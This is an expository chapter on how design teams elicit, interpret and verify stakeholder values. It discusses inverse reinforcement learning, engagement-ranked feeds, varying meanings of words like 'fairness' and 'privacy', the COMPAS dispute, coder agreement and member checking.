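Researchers can also study what people say unprompted. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small display and a camera, was widely discussed online because a wearer could film people without their noticing. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) studied these discussions to see how people put new meanings of privacy into words, a process they call "morality in the making".

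The study responded to Collingridge's dilemma. The researchers looked at how the meaning of privacy was already changing as people came to terms with the glasses, rather than trying to predict what it would mean once everyone wore them. They describe this as a modest form of anticipation. A design team could do the same with a new product. For example, someone who has never minded security cameras may object to the glasses because he can't tell when they are recording. The team would learn that privacy now includes knowing when a camera is on, and it could add a recording light.

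Studying online comments is one of the cheapest methods because the material already exists, even early on. But people who post comments aren't typical of everyone the product will affect, and many of those discussing a new device won't have tried it. The researcher usually can't ask them what they meant, either. Kudina argues in her later book that research on how people interpret a technology has to consider their particular concerns and their social and cultural surroundings, and researchers can learn little about these from a short anonymous comment. Online discussions are still a good source of possible meanings, which the team can then ask stakeholders about in person.

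### How AI systems infer values from behavior

People may not know or admit what they value, and watching them avoids this problem. Ethnographers spend a long time with a group and take part in its daily life, which is expensive and may change how people behave. Software can observe far more people at a much lower cost, and computer scientists have developed ways to infer people's goals from the resulting data.

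One of these, inverse reinforcement learning, uses a reward function, which is a formula that scores each action in each situation. On the assumption that the person acts to get the highest total score, a program searches for a formula that would make the observed behavior the best choice.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt this idea to several values at once. They start with a set of labels for the values that matter in a particular field. The program then learns how well different actions serve each value and how much weight each person gives it. The total score is a weighted sum:

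score = w₁ × (score for value 1) + w₂ × (score for value 2) + …

A simple case shows what a program can learn from this. Suppose that a driver has two routes. Route A scores 8 for speed and 4 for safety, and route B scores 5 for speed and 6 for safety. If the weight for speed is w and the weight for safety is 1 − w, the totals are:

- Route A: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w
- Route B: 5w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − w

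Route A has the higher total whenever w, the weight on speed, is greater than 0.4. If the driver takes it, the program can infer that speed has more than 40% of the weight, but the driver may still care more about safety. More trips with different route options would narrow the range. If route A were both faster and safer, though, every driver would choose it, and their choice would give no information about the weights.

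Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that many reward functions fit the same behavior. Researchers choose among these functions by adding further requirements, but the requirements come from the researchers, not from the person whose behavior they are studying. In one of the paper's two test cases, which involved choosing routes in a network modeled on Shanghai's roads, the values tended to be correlated, which made their weights harder to learn.

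The method also can't discover a value that isn't on the list. If the labels are speed and safety, the manager who enjoys sitting in traffic will look bad at choosing routes. Someone still has to identify the values by other means before the software can estimate how people weigh them.

Both tests were simulations with software agents, and the method assumes that an agent acts mainly on its values. Real drivers may take route A because they have always done so, because their navigation app suggests it or because route B is closed to trucks. The program would classify a habit or a lack of options as a priority and still produce an exact-looking number. Before trusting that number, a team has to check what alternatives people had, as with the commuters who had no bus.

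### When people click on things they don't want

Social media companies infer users' preferences from their behavior on a huge scale. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it. A company that treats engagement as a sign of what people want to see will show them more of whatever holds their attention.

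In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) checked this against what users said. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

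The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Users' answers about the tweets | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
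| How users felt about the other political side after reading | −0.17 |
| Whether they wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 |
| Whether they wanted to see political tweets like it | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. When Milli and colleagues asked users, they liked the algorithm's tweets only very slightly better overall, and they liked its political tweets slightly less. Judging by time alone would therefore overstate users' preference for the algorithm's tweets overall and get the direction wrong for political ones.

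Asking people what they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each user rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the user's own side also fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Many users might say they value civil debate and still approve of a tweet that insults their opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by avoiding hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and users did not see more tweets from their own side.

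The third feed is weaker evidence than the main comparison, since the researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per user, half of which the algorithm had selected. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a large 2020 survey, and they rated each tweet in a questionnaire instead of scrolling through a feed. The study covers two weeks and one version of the algorithm. It still gives a clear reason not to treat clicks as a direct measure of what people value. Rating buttons have some of the same weaknesses.

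### Combining methods

Every method misses something, so it makes sense to use at least two with different weaknesses. Friedman and colleagues intend the fourteen methods in their survey to be used together. Pommeranz and colleagues recommend letting people express themselves in more than one form, because some of their participants tagged pictures easily while others needed whole sentences or a conversation.

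The right combination of methods depends mainly on how much time the team has and whether people already know the technology. Nobody has tested the combinations in the table below against each other, so they are a starting point based on each method's strengths and weaknesses.

| Time available | People know the technology or something similar | The technology is new to them |
|---|---|---|
| A few days | Hold laddering interviews that begin with a recent incident. Show a value list at the end | Ask how people manage now, then discuss one open-ended scenario. Read online discussions of similar products beforehand |
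| A few weeks | Have people take photographs or keep a diary for a week, then interview them. If there are usage data, use them to choose what to ask about | Hold workshops with scenarios or a role-playing game, then interview some participants alone |
| A few months | Observe and interview people first. Then write a questionnaire in their own words to learn how common each view is | Let people try a prototype at home or at work. Interview them before, during and after the trial, with short diaries in between |

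When people know the technology, the team should ask mostly about what they have already done and felt. Usage data can help the interviewer find questions to ask. If the nursing home's records show that a daughter opens the virtual room every night at three, the interviewer can ask her about it. The records would look the same whether what she sees reassures her or she hates doing it and feels unable to stop.

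People need some experience of a new technology before their answers about it mean much, and a rough prototype is usually better than a polished description. In a nursing home, a researcher could send a resident's relative a simple drawing of the resident's room every hour for a week. This would cost very little and require no working sensors, and the relative would find out what it is like to be able to look in on the resident.

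If a team has money for only one method, interviews about particular incidents are the safest choice, because the interviewer can ask what someone meant. If it can afford a second, it should choose one that doesn't depend on how well the same people explain themselves, such as observation or a trial. Questionnaires are best left until the team knows which questions to ask, unless the team's main purpose is to compare large groups.

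## Why the same value word can mean different things to different people

Interviews, diaries and workshops give a design team a collection of value words. A nursing home resident asks for privacy, her daughter says her mother's privacy matters to her too, and the designer writes "privacy" in the notes with two ticks beside it. One of the two shortcuts that Boenink and Kudina trace to the entity view is assuming that once people have named their values, everyone present knows what they meant.

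The assumption implies that people who use the same word mean roughly the same thing by it and would notice if they didn't. Researchers have tested both claims, though the most direct test used much simpler words than "privacy".

### How much ordinary words vary

For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people online in the United States. They gave each person one word, either an animal such as "finch" or the name of a politician such as Abraham Lincoln. The person answered 36 similarity questions, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Every question appeared twice, and participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with their answer.

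When asked twice, people gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they weren't answering at random. But two randomly chosen people were as likely to disagree as to agree.

To estimate the number of meanings, Marti and colleagues used a statistical model that sorts people into groups with similar answers. The model adds a group only when the answers would otherwise be hard to explain. It also allows for people's inconsistency, so a careless click doesn't count as a new meaning. With samples of up to about 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians.

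A sample of this size will miss rare meanings. The researchers therefore borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area from the ones they have caught. If many species turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all. In a simple form, the estimate is:

unseen species ≈ (species seen once)² / (2 × species seen twice)

Suppose a biologist finds ten species, four of them once and two twice. The formula gives 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 unseen species, or 14 in total. Marti and colleagues used a refined version, with groups of people instead of species. Their estimates ranged from about 5 to about 50, depending on the word, and they conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants.

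The large number of variants matters because no single one was used by nearly everyone. The chance that two random people shared a variant was between 14% and 70% for the animals, and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

Participants were mostly unaware of this. They expected about two-thirds of people to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. Even when hardly anyone shared their answer, most thought they were in the majority. Their guesses rose only for answers that more than about 80% of people gave.

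A second experiment with 1,000 people used a different task, yes-or-no questions about features, and found similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

### What finches and politicians can show about values

Two people who disagree about whether seals are graceful can still point to the same seal, so one could say that they share the meaning of "seal" and merely have different opinions about seals. Marti and colleagues count any reliable difference in how people compare or describe a thing as a difference in their concept of it, though they acknowledge that some of the disagreement may be about adjectives such as "graceful". On a narrower definition of meaning, their estimate of ten to thirty concepts per word would be too high.

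This objection is weaker for value words, because nobody can point to privacy. When a resident asks for it, the designer needs to know which intrusions she minds, and the experiments measured associations of this kind. The meanings of politicians' names also varied more than those of animals, so a politically charged word like "fairness" probably varies at least as much as "finch". But this is an extrapolation, since the study included no value words. Some value words may vary less among specialists, because a law or a professional code defines them. Doctors in one country probably agree fairly well on what informed consent requires.

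For a design team, the overconfidence is probably more important than the number of variants. The number depends on the statistical model and on which animals the researchers compared, while the guesses are a direct measurement. The guesses also suggest that misunderstandings about values can last because people who expect others to agree with them have no reason to ask what "privacy" means. A unanimous vote for privacy is therefore weak evidence that a group wants the same thing. However, participants in the study never talked to each other, and people in a real meeting may discover some of their differences when someone gives an example.

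### One value, different examples

Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, note that in surveys covering more than 50 countries, people rank values in much the same order, and country explains only 2% to 12% of the differences between individuals. Yet many people are convinced that foreigners have different values. The researchers suspected that people share the abstract values but connect them with different behavior. They cite earlier research on Turkey, where people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but were less supportive of equality between men and women.

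In one study, 630 people from universities in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales, most of them students, described situations in which a value was important. The study covered 23 values, and usually 25 to 40 people in each country answered for each one. For protecting the environment, 62% of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of the Indians. For creativity, 57% of the British participants mentioned art, compared with 6% of the Indians. When Brazilians gave examples of wealth, they often described a good family life.

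Only the differences over rubbish and art were large by the researchers' standard. People within each country disagreed so much that few examples were typical of any country. In India, no single example of any value was given by half or more of the participants. But the Indian answers are hard to interpret, because many were very short and the participants may have found it difficult to write about values in English.

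In the second study, 677 students in Brazil and Britain matched 137 of these and similar examples to values, choosing for each among six values or "don't know". For 86 examples, students in both countries clearly favored the value the researchers had in mind. Recycling, for instance, had come up more often in Britain, but 54 of 67 Brazilians recognized it as a way of protecting the environment.

The countries did differ on a few examples. Most of the Brazilians connected traveling with pleasure, while most of the British students connected it with freedom. "Living your own life and not following the crowd" represented freedom to 83% of the British students and self-discipline to 84% of the Brazilians.

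Hanel and colleagues conclude that people in different countries have similar ideas of the abstract values but think of different examples. The matching task supports this only up to a point, because it was fairly easy. Students only had to see that recycling has more to do with the environment than with ambition or obedience. They could do this and still mean quite different things when they say that the environment matters to them.

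Different examples of the same value are enough to cause trouble in a design project. Suppose a city asks residents whether its new app should help protect the environment, and everyone says yes. Some are thinking of reporting overflowing bins, and others of planning trips without a car. They would all accept both ideas as environmental, but many will be disappointed with the app. The city can't avoid this by finding out what people of each nationality usually mean, because most of the variation was between people from the same country.

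### Differences that show up in drawings

Words may hide some differences that pictures reveal. Pera, Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts*, analyzed 2.6 billion drawings of 344 concepts from 236 countries and territories. The drawings came from QuickDraw, an online game in which players have 20 seconds to draw something, such as a pizza, while a program tries to recognize it.

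The researchers used software to group drawings that looked alike. The median concept had two common forms. Most people drew a donut the same way, but they drew a pizza either whole or as a slice. They drew a phone as a landline or as one of several kinds of smartphone.

The researchers then compared countries by their drawings, by the words for the same concepts in their main languages, and by their answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of values and beliefs. Similarities between countries' drawings matched the survey 32% more closely than similarities between their words did.

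This suggests that drawings carry cultural information that words leave out, but it is weak evidence of what people mean by a value. The two common drawings of a fish differ only in whether it faces left or right, which doesn't amount to two different ideas of a fish. The measure based on words compares languages, so it can hardly detect differences between countries that share a language. About 41% of the drawings came from the United States, and Pera and colleagues had no information about players' ages or education. The game is also limited to things that people can draw in 20 seconds, which excludes a value like autonomy.

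The drawings are still a useful reminder of how easily people can miss a practical difference when they use the same word. A manager and a resident may agree that every room needs a phone, and find out only when they sketch it that one of them meant a landline with large buttons.

### What different professions mean by fairness

Training can also change what a word means to someone. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) reviewed writing on fairness from their own fields, including law, statistics and computer science, and followed the references into philosophy. They found that people from different fields use the same word for ideas that overlap only partly.

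| Field | What fairness often means | Something people in the field might call unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Decisions don't discriminate by race, sex or other protected characteristics, and people can see and challenge the evidence against them | A lender uses ZIP codes, which puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage without a good business reason |
| Philosophy | Several rival ideas. In John Rawls's version, people would accept the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it | A rule that only the people at the top would choose |
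| Social science | Institutions and power relations give people real opportunities | A program ignores race but learns from records that reflect racist policing |
| Mathematics and computer science | A property that someone can calculate, such as equal shares or equal error rates | A program makes more mistakes about one group than about another |

A definition from one field can seem absurd in another. Demographic parity, a statistical test of fairness, requires a program to accept the same share of each group. A program that carefully selects 80% of the men who apply could pass this test by accepting 80% of the women at random. A well-qualified woman could then lose her place by chance, while a man with the same record would get in. Most people would call that unfair, and a lawyer would point out that the program treats applicants differently because of their sex.

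The review shows a range of meanings in published work, but not how common each one is, because Mulligan and colleagues didn't survey people in these fields. They add that "privacy", "accountability" and "transparency" cause similar confusion. In *Finding the value of values*, a commentary on research about public values, Scharlach likewise argues that the confusion affects many kinds of values and individual value terms.

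### Two fair tools

Mulligan and colleagues apply their analysis to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In May 2016, the news organization ProPublica published a study of its use in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, the tool had rated Black defendants as high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. ProPublica called this unfair. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the tool was fair because a given score meant the same risk of another arrest regardless of race.

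Both could be right about the numbers. In an invented example, a tool assesses 100 people in each of two groups, A and B, and flags those it rates as likely to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 60 | 20 |
| People the tool flags | 60 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 45 | 15 |
| Wrong flags | 15 | 5 |
| How often a flag is right | 45 / 60 = 75% | 15 / 20 = 75% |
| Share of reoffenders the tool misses | 15 / 60 = 25% | 5 / 20 = 25% |
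| Share of non-reoffenders the tool flags | 15 / 40 = 37.5% | 5 / 80 = 6.25% |

A judge who reads the flags will find the tool fair, because a flag is right 75% of the time in both groups. A man in group A who will never commit another crime will find it unfair, because he is six times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a similar man in group B.

The tool can produce this result without using group membership. In both groups, it flags three-quarters of the people who reoffend and makes one wrong flag for every three correct ones. The number of wrong flags is therefore a quarter of the number of reoffenders, which gives 15 in group A and 5 in group B. But only 40 people in group A don't reoffend, compared with 80 in group B, so people who don't reoffend are much more likely to be wrongly flagged in group A.

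Researchers showed that the demands of Northpointe and ProPublica conflict mathematically. In this example, the tool could meet both only by missing a far larger share of reoffenders in group A than in group B. Out of every 1,000 people in group A, 600 reoffend. If the tool wrongly flags 6.25% of the other 400, that is 25 people. For 75% of its flags to be right, it can correctly flag only 75 people. It would then miss 525 of the 600 reoffenders, or 87.5%, while still missing 25% in group B. If the victims of these crimes mostly live near the offenders, people in group A's neighborhoods could reasonably call this unfair too.

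Two people can both demand a fair tool and want different ones. If a team writes down only "fairness" after talking to each of them, it still doesn't know which tool to build. *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* (Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that, in software generally, the word "fairness" can't guide what a system does until someone says what it means in a particular context.

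The example is simpler than the real dispute. Courts can count arrests but not crimes, so if the police watch one group more closely, its members will look more likely to reoffend than they are. Some people in the COMPAS debate were also concerned with more than the scores. Legislators hoped that risk assessment tools would reduce the influence of judges' biases. But a senior judge told the researcher Angèle Christin that the same defendant could get a completely different decision two weeks later, and that this was still justice. The judge regarded the variation that the legislators wanted to get rid of as part of the job.

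Even the word "algorithm" has caused confusion, because computer scientists usually mean a procedure that turns inputs into outputs, while many social scientists include the people who use it. Someone who asks whether an algorithm used in court is fair may be asking about the formula alone or also about the people in the courtroom who use it. The meaning can also vary within one project. *A tool, connector, or data processor*, a study of a Danish child welfare project, describes how scientists and developers worked with several versions of what they called "the" algorithm.

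Mulligan and colleagues turn their review into a set of questions that people can use to explain what they mean by fairness, such as what it is for, who could violate it and where the system ends. They use these questions to clarify the COMPAS debate after the fact. They don't report a trial with a design team, so we don't yet know whether the questions would have prevented the confusion.

### What counts as helping an unemployed person

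People on one project can also differ about what they are trying to achieve. Danish municipalities tested an algorithm that estimates how long an unemployed person will keep receiving benefits, using data such as age, education and history of illness. A job consultant who opens a client's file may see a warning of long-term unemployment. In 2020, Naja Holten Møller, Irina Shklovski and Thomas Hildebrandt published a study of possible alternatives.

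The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers* questions the assumption that the goal is always to get the client a job. It suggests that for the most vulnerable people, it may be better to clarify quickly how long things will take. The consultants in the study worried about how the algorithm would affect their judgement, particularly of vulnerable clients.

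Suppose a client had a stroke six months ago. If the goal is a job, an algorithm is useful when it shows the consultant that the client is likely to be out of work for a long time. That prediction helps the client little if the goal is clarity. He needs to know when a doctor will assess him and when the job center will decide what happens next, so a useful system would help speed up the assessment and the decision.

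Flügge, Hildebrandt and Holten Møller (2021) found that caseworkers considered AI valuable when it strengthened their position, for example when they had to persuade managers that a case needed extra resources. A forecast of long unemployment might help them do that even if it did nothing for the client directly.

Everyone could sincerely say that the system should help unemployed people. Officials could mean shorter periods on benefits, consultants better support for difficult cases, and the man who had the stroke an end to the uncertainty. The university's account shows that the goal is open to question, but it supports the researchers' proposal less well because it gives no figures on how many unemployed people would put clarity before a job.

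### Three disagreements that look alike

When two people argue about a value, they may mean different things by the word, as the nursing home's designer and the resident with the new friend do with "privacy". They don't disagree about how much privacy matters. Once they understand each other, the designer can try to provide both kinds of privacy.

People can also agree on what a value word means but have different priorities, in which case explaining the word again won't help. For example, a daughter may understand that her mother wants to keep her visitors private, and agree that this is a matter of privacy, but still think that safety comes first.

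Other disputes are about the concept itself. In the 1950s, the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as art and democracy "essentially contested". People use such words to praise things that have several good features, but disagree about which features matter most. Each side knows how the others use the word and argues that its own use is better.

Mulligan and colleagues say that people often describe fairness in this way, and they give an example from American law. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the Supreme Court decided whether a law school could consider applicants' race to admit more minority students. The majority held that equal protection under the law allowed this. Justice Clarence Thomas argued that equal protection forbids classifying people by race at all. The justices had read each other's opinions, so a better definition would not have ended the argument.

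A team can find out which kind of disagreement it is facing by asking people, "If we used a different word for each thing you want, what would you still disagree about?"

| Answer | Kind of disagreement | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or very little | Different meanings | Write down both descriptions and look for a design that satisfies both |
| Which of them should come first | Different priorities | Record each person's order and reasons, and look for a design that reduces the conflict |
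| Which of them is really fair | A dispute over the concept | Record both views with their arguments, and leave the choice to the later ethical judgement |

In the invented example, the team could call one demand "equally reliable flags" and the other "equal risk of a wrong flag". If the judge and the man from group A want both demands met and differ only about which matters more, they have different priorities. If the judge insists that fairness means equally reliable flags, and the man says no tool can be fair while innocent people in his group run a higher risk of a wrong flag, they disagree about the concept of fairness. The Danish officials and consultants would probably say they disagree about which goal comes first, since both know the difference between finding a job and getting a clear answer.

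The question works only if people have already described what they want in concrete terms, which takes careful interviewing. They may also answer that they disagree about the facts, such as how often the tool is wrong, in which case the team needs better evidence. One argument can contain several kinds of disagreement. For example, after the designer and the resident have clarified what each means by privacy, the daughter may still want to put safety first.

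The most damaging mistake is to treat a dispute over a concept as a misunderstanding. To end the confusion about fairness, a team might define it in the project glossary as equally reliable flags, because these are easy to measure. The team may think it is only clarifying a term, but if a law or contract requires the tool to be fair, it has also decided what counts as meeting that requirement. It has then ruled against the man from group A without answering his argument.

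## Interpreting the material and checking the reading

Before a team defines fairness or privacy in its glossary, someone has to interpret the interviews. Interpretation involves working out what a statement or practice means to the people concerned, then testing that reading. Researchers can easily skip the testing because, once they have found one plausible reading, they may not notice another.

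### From transcript to value

Suppose a researcher has interviewed a nursing home resident about the fall detector and its virtual room. In this invented passage, the resident explains when she wants it on:

> They asked did I want it on at night, and I said yes, put it on, my daughter sleeps better. But when the girl comes to wash me I say, you turn that off. Nobody needs to see that. Fifty years married, and my husband never saw me like that.

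The procedure below is slower than writing a label such as "privacy" in the margin. Most of it follows interpretative phenomenological analysis, which psychologists developed in the 1990s to study how people make sense of experiences such as serious illness. Kudina proposes using the method to study how people make moral sense of technology.

1. Before opening the transcript, the researcher writes down what she expects to find and why. She might write that residents will dislike the system because she would dislike it herself.
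2. She reads the whole interview at least twice, the first time without marking anything.
3. She marks every passage in which the resident approves of something, objects to it, or sounds proud, ashamed or relieved. Her labels are the resident's own words, such as "nobody needs to see that".
4. She writes down what each passage seems to mean to this resident, in a full sentence. Then she tries to write a second sentence that fits the passage equally well.
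5. She tests both sentences against the rest of the interview and looks hardest for remarks that don't fit.
6. She goes through the other interviews in the same way, one at a time, and only then compares them.
7. She gives the value a name and keeps the sentences and quotations with it.

The researcher names the value last because the name will influence how she reads everything afterwards. Once she has written "privacy" beside one resident's remark, she will probably read the next resident's remark as being about privacy too. She writes full sentences so that residents can say whether the sentences are true of them. The word "privacy" alone would be a poor check, because hardly anyone would deny caring about it.

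Reading this way takes time, so studies that use interpretative phenomenological analysis usually have few participants. A team with sixty interviews could apply the whole procedure to six or eight that differ as much as possible, then use the resulting sentences as provisional labels for the rest. Software can help with the sorting, but the team needs to check its labels too.

### Two readings of one passage

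The resident may not want anyone outside the room to see her body, a concern usually called privacy. Or she may not want her daughter to think of her as someone who can't wash herself, which is closer to dignity. The remark about her husband fits both readings, since he may never have seen her undressed in a bright room, or he may never have seen her helpless.

The rest of the interview may not show which reading is right. She might say that she has always drawn the curtains before changing, which supports the first reading, and that she tells her daughter on the phone that she is "managing fine", which supports the second.

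The designers need to know which reading is right. The virtual room already hides the resident's body, so it would satisfy her on the first reading. But if the model shows a second figure beside her bed for twenty minutes every morning, her daughter can work out what is happening, so on the second reading the system has to show nothing during care.

The researcher can go back and ask, "Suppose your daughter couldn't see you, but could tell that someone was helping you wash. Would that be all right?" If the resident says yes, the first reading is probably correct; if she says no, the second probably is. The question describes a situation without mentioning "privacy" or "dignity" because asking the resident to choose between those words would make her answer in the researcher's terms.

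The resident may also give an answer that fits neither reading, such as that her daughter knows all about the washing but her son-in-law looks at the screen too. The researcher then has to write a new sentence. If the researcher can't go back to the resident, she should report both readings. The designers could include a switch that turns the system off during care, which would satisfy either reading.

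### What the researcher brings to the reading

The first step of the procedure, writing down expectations, follows from Gadamer's idea of prejudgement. Gadamer argued that people always start reading with some expectation of what they will find, and couldn't understand anything without one. A researcher who knew nothing about modesty or old age would have no idea why the resident wants the system off. Expectations are dangerous when the researcher doesn't notice them.

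Writing down her expectations doesn't rid the researcher of them. Romele (2024), in *Towards a Hermeneutic Phenomenology of Technology*, likewise says that becoming aware of one's biases does not mean renouncing them. The researcher can use the note later to test her readings. If every reading matches what she expected, she should ask a colleague with different expectations, perhaps someone who has worked as a carer, to read the same interviews.

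Gadamer also wrote of merging horizons. A horizon is what someone can see from where she stands. To understand another person, a reader has to widen her own view until the other person's statement makes sense, but she doesn't have to give it up and adopt the other's. The researcher may start out thinking of privacy as control over images and information, then learn from the resident that people can also want to hide that they need help. The researcher might never have thought of this herself, and the resident might never have put it into words if the researcher hadn't asked.

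Romele criticizes Gadamer for treating meaning as something that emerges between two speakers, leaving them little to do except receive it. Whether or not this is fair to Gadamer, it is a good warning for interviewers, because a researcher can feel that she and the resident have finally understood each other when the resident is only being polite. Romele also notes that people interpret only until they are satisfied, typically when they reach a temporary consensus, so a team should decide beforehand what will satisfy it. A reasonable standard is that the speaker accepts the interpretation and that it correctly predicts her answer about a new situation.

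### What agreement between coders shows

Many teams check their interpretation by having two people label the same passages independently. For example, two coders might go through 100 passages and decide whether each one is about privacy.

| | Coder B: privacy | Coder B: not privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: privacy | 30 | 10 |
| Coder A: not privacy | 10 | 50 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 passages, but some of this agreement could be luck. Each coder chose "privacy" for 40% of the passages. If they had done so at random, they would both have said "privacy" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both have said "not privacy" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Chance alone would produce 52% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

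kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. A kappa of 0.58 is moderate agreement by common rules of thumb.

Kappa also depends on how common the label is. If both coders had chosen "privacy" for only 5 passages, rejected it for 75 and disagreed on the other 20, with each coder alone choosing it for 10, they would still agree 80% of the time. But chance would produce 74.5% agreement, and kappa would be only about 0.22. A team can therefore report 80% agreement on a rare value even though its coders seldom agree on where it occurs.

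Even perfect agreement between the coders wouldn't show that the resident would accept their label. If their instructions count every objection to being visible as privacy, both will label her passage "privacy" and kappa can reach 1, even though she may be worried about her dignity. The coders have applied the same instructions consistently, but they may share the same mistaken expectation.

The 20 passages on which the coders disagree are more useful than the score, because they may show where a definition is unclear or a passage has two readings. In *Wikibench*, a system built by Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024), volunteer Wikipedia editors label changes to articles as damaging or not and say how confident they are. The researchers treat disagreement with low confidence as a sign of an ambiguous case, while disagreement with high confidence more likely reflects a real difference in perspective.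 Interview coders could record their confidence to sort their disagreements in the same way, and the team could take the ambiguous passages back to the speakers first.

### Taking the reading back to the speaker

In member checking, researchers return material to participants for correction. *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking* describes several forms, including returning transcripts, asking for comments on preliminary results and holding another open conversation to refine the meaning. Many regard member checking as one of the most powerful ways to make an interpretation trustworthy.

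Quick checks with participants often change nothing. For *Giving an account of patients' experience*, a study of care for hip and knee osteoarthritis, researchers gave participants a one-page summary of the themes, and everyone agreed with it. In *Patients' expectations and experiences of stem cell therapy*, interviewers summarized the main points at the end of each interview and offered a written summary about a week later. None of the 30 participants asked for another interview. For *A snapshot on a journey from frustration to readiness*, a study of technology adoption in Irish public health, eight people received their own quotations arranged under the researchers' themes. Five confirmed the interpretation and three didn't reply.

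These results may mean that the researchers had understood everyone correctly. They may also mean that people were too busy or polite to object, or that the summaries were too general to be wrong. For example, a resident who reads that "participants valued privacy and safety" has little to correct.

Showing participants what researchers have written about them can reveal misinterpretations. In *Understanding changes and stability in the long-term use of technologies by seniors*, researchers mailed each participant a summary soon after each interview. One woman felt that they had misinterpreted her, so they discussed it with her and took it into account in the analysis. Later, they visited 25 of the 33 participants to go over the findings about each person, and the participants recognized themselves very well. Of the other eight, three had health problems, three had died and the researchers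 had lost contact with two. A team that leaves this check until the end of a long project with older people will miss some of the participants it most needs to ask.

The check that changed the interpretation most also required the most work from participants. For *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies*, a study of Indigenous people's perspectives in British Columbia, six interviewees joined one or two researchers in analyzing the material. They used sticky notes, construction paper and colored markers to show how ideas connected. The interviewees confirmed some of the first themes, but also led the researchers to revise concepts that didn't match their experience and merge ideas that overlapped.

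This pattern suggests that people correct more when they work with the material than when they receive a summary of it. But the studies differed in many other ways, including their topics and participants. None of these checks compared the findings before and after with an independent measure of what people meant, so they show that returning findings to people can change the findings, but not that it makes them more accurate.

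*Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* lists ten common misperceptions, including the belief that qualitative research requires member checking. Participants are often badly placed to judge results that combine many people's anonymous statements, and some ask researchers to remove or rewrite what they said. Using member checking without considering these problems can make the findings less valid.

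A design team should therefore show people its interpretations of what they said. It can give the resident her passage with both interpretations below it and ask which is closer to what she meant, or what both leave out. It should do this within a week or two, while she still remembers the conversation.

### When the speaker and the researcher disagree

Boenink and Kudina leave open whose interpretation to use when the speaker and the researcher still disagree after further conversation. The best answer depends on what the disagreement is about.

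| Disagreement | What the researcher can do |
|---|---|
| What the speaker meant | Use the speaker's account, since she has the best evidence, and keep the original quotation beside it |
| What she does | Report her account and the observations separately, and ask her about the difference |
| Why she does it | Record both explanations and look for a situation in which they predict different behavior |
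| What is true of the whole group | Note that the finding doesn't fit her, and check whether it fits others |
| Whether she still holds the view | Add the new statement with its date. If she wants to withdraw the old one, follow the consent agreement |

The researcher who watched consultations concluded that doctors value speed over autonomy, but the doctors deny it. Both sides may agree that the doctors often interrupted patients and disagree only about why. If the doctors blame ten-minute appointments, the researcher can watch them on a day with longer ones. If they still interrupt as often, her reading becomes more likely, though they may be interrupting out of habit. If they stop, her reading was wrong, and the team has learned that a faster information system might give patients more of a say.

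When no such test is possible, the researcher can report that she thinks the doctors put speed first and that the doctors disagree. She shouldn't report speed as "the doctors' value", because whoever makes the later ethical judgement will think the doctors said this themselves.

### Letting stakeholders check each other

Stakeholders can also check how well they understand one another. Before the daughter argues for more monitoring, the researcher asks her to explain what her mother wants. If the daughter says, "You don't want people to see you in your nightdress," the mother may answer that she doesn't care about the nightdress. The mother keeps correcting her until the mother is satisfied with the explanation. Then the mother explains what her daughter wants and the daughter corrects her, though neither has to agree with the other.

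The exercise takes only a few minutes, but it is unsuitable for people who are afraid of each other. A resident who depends on her daughter may accept a poor summary to avoid conflict. In such cases, the researcher can meet each person alone and carry the summaries between them.

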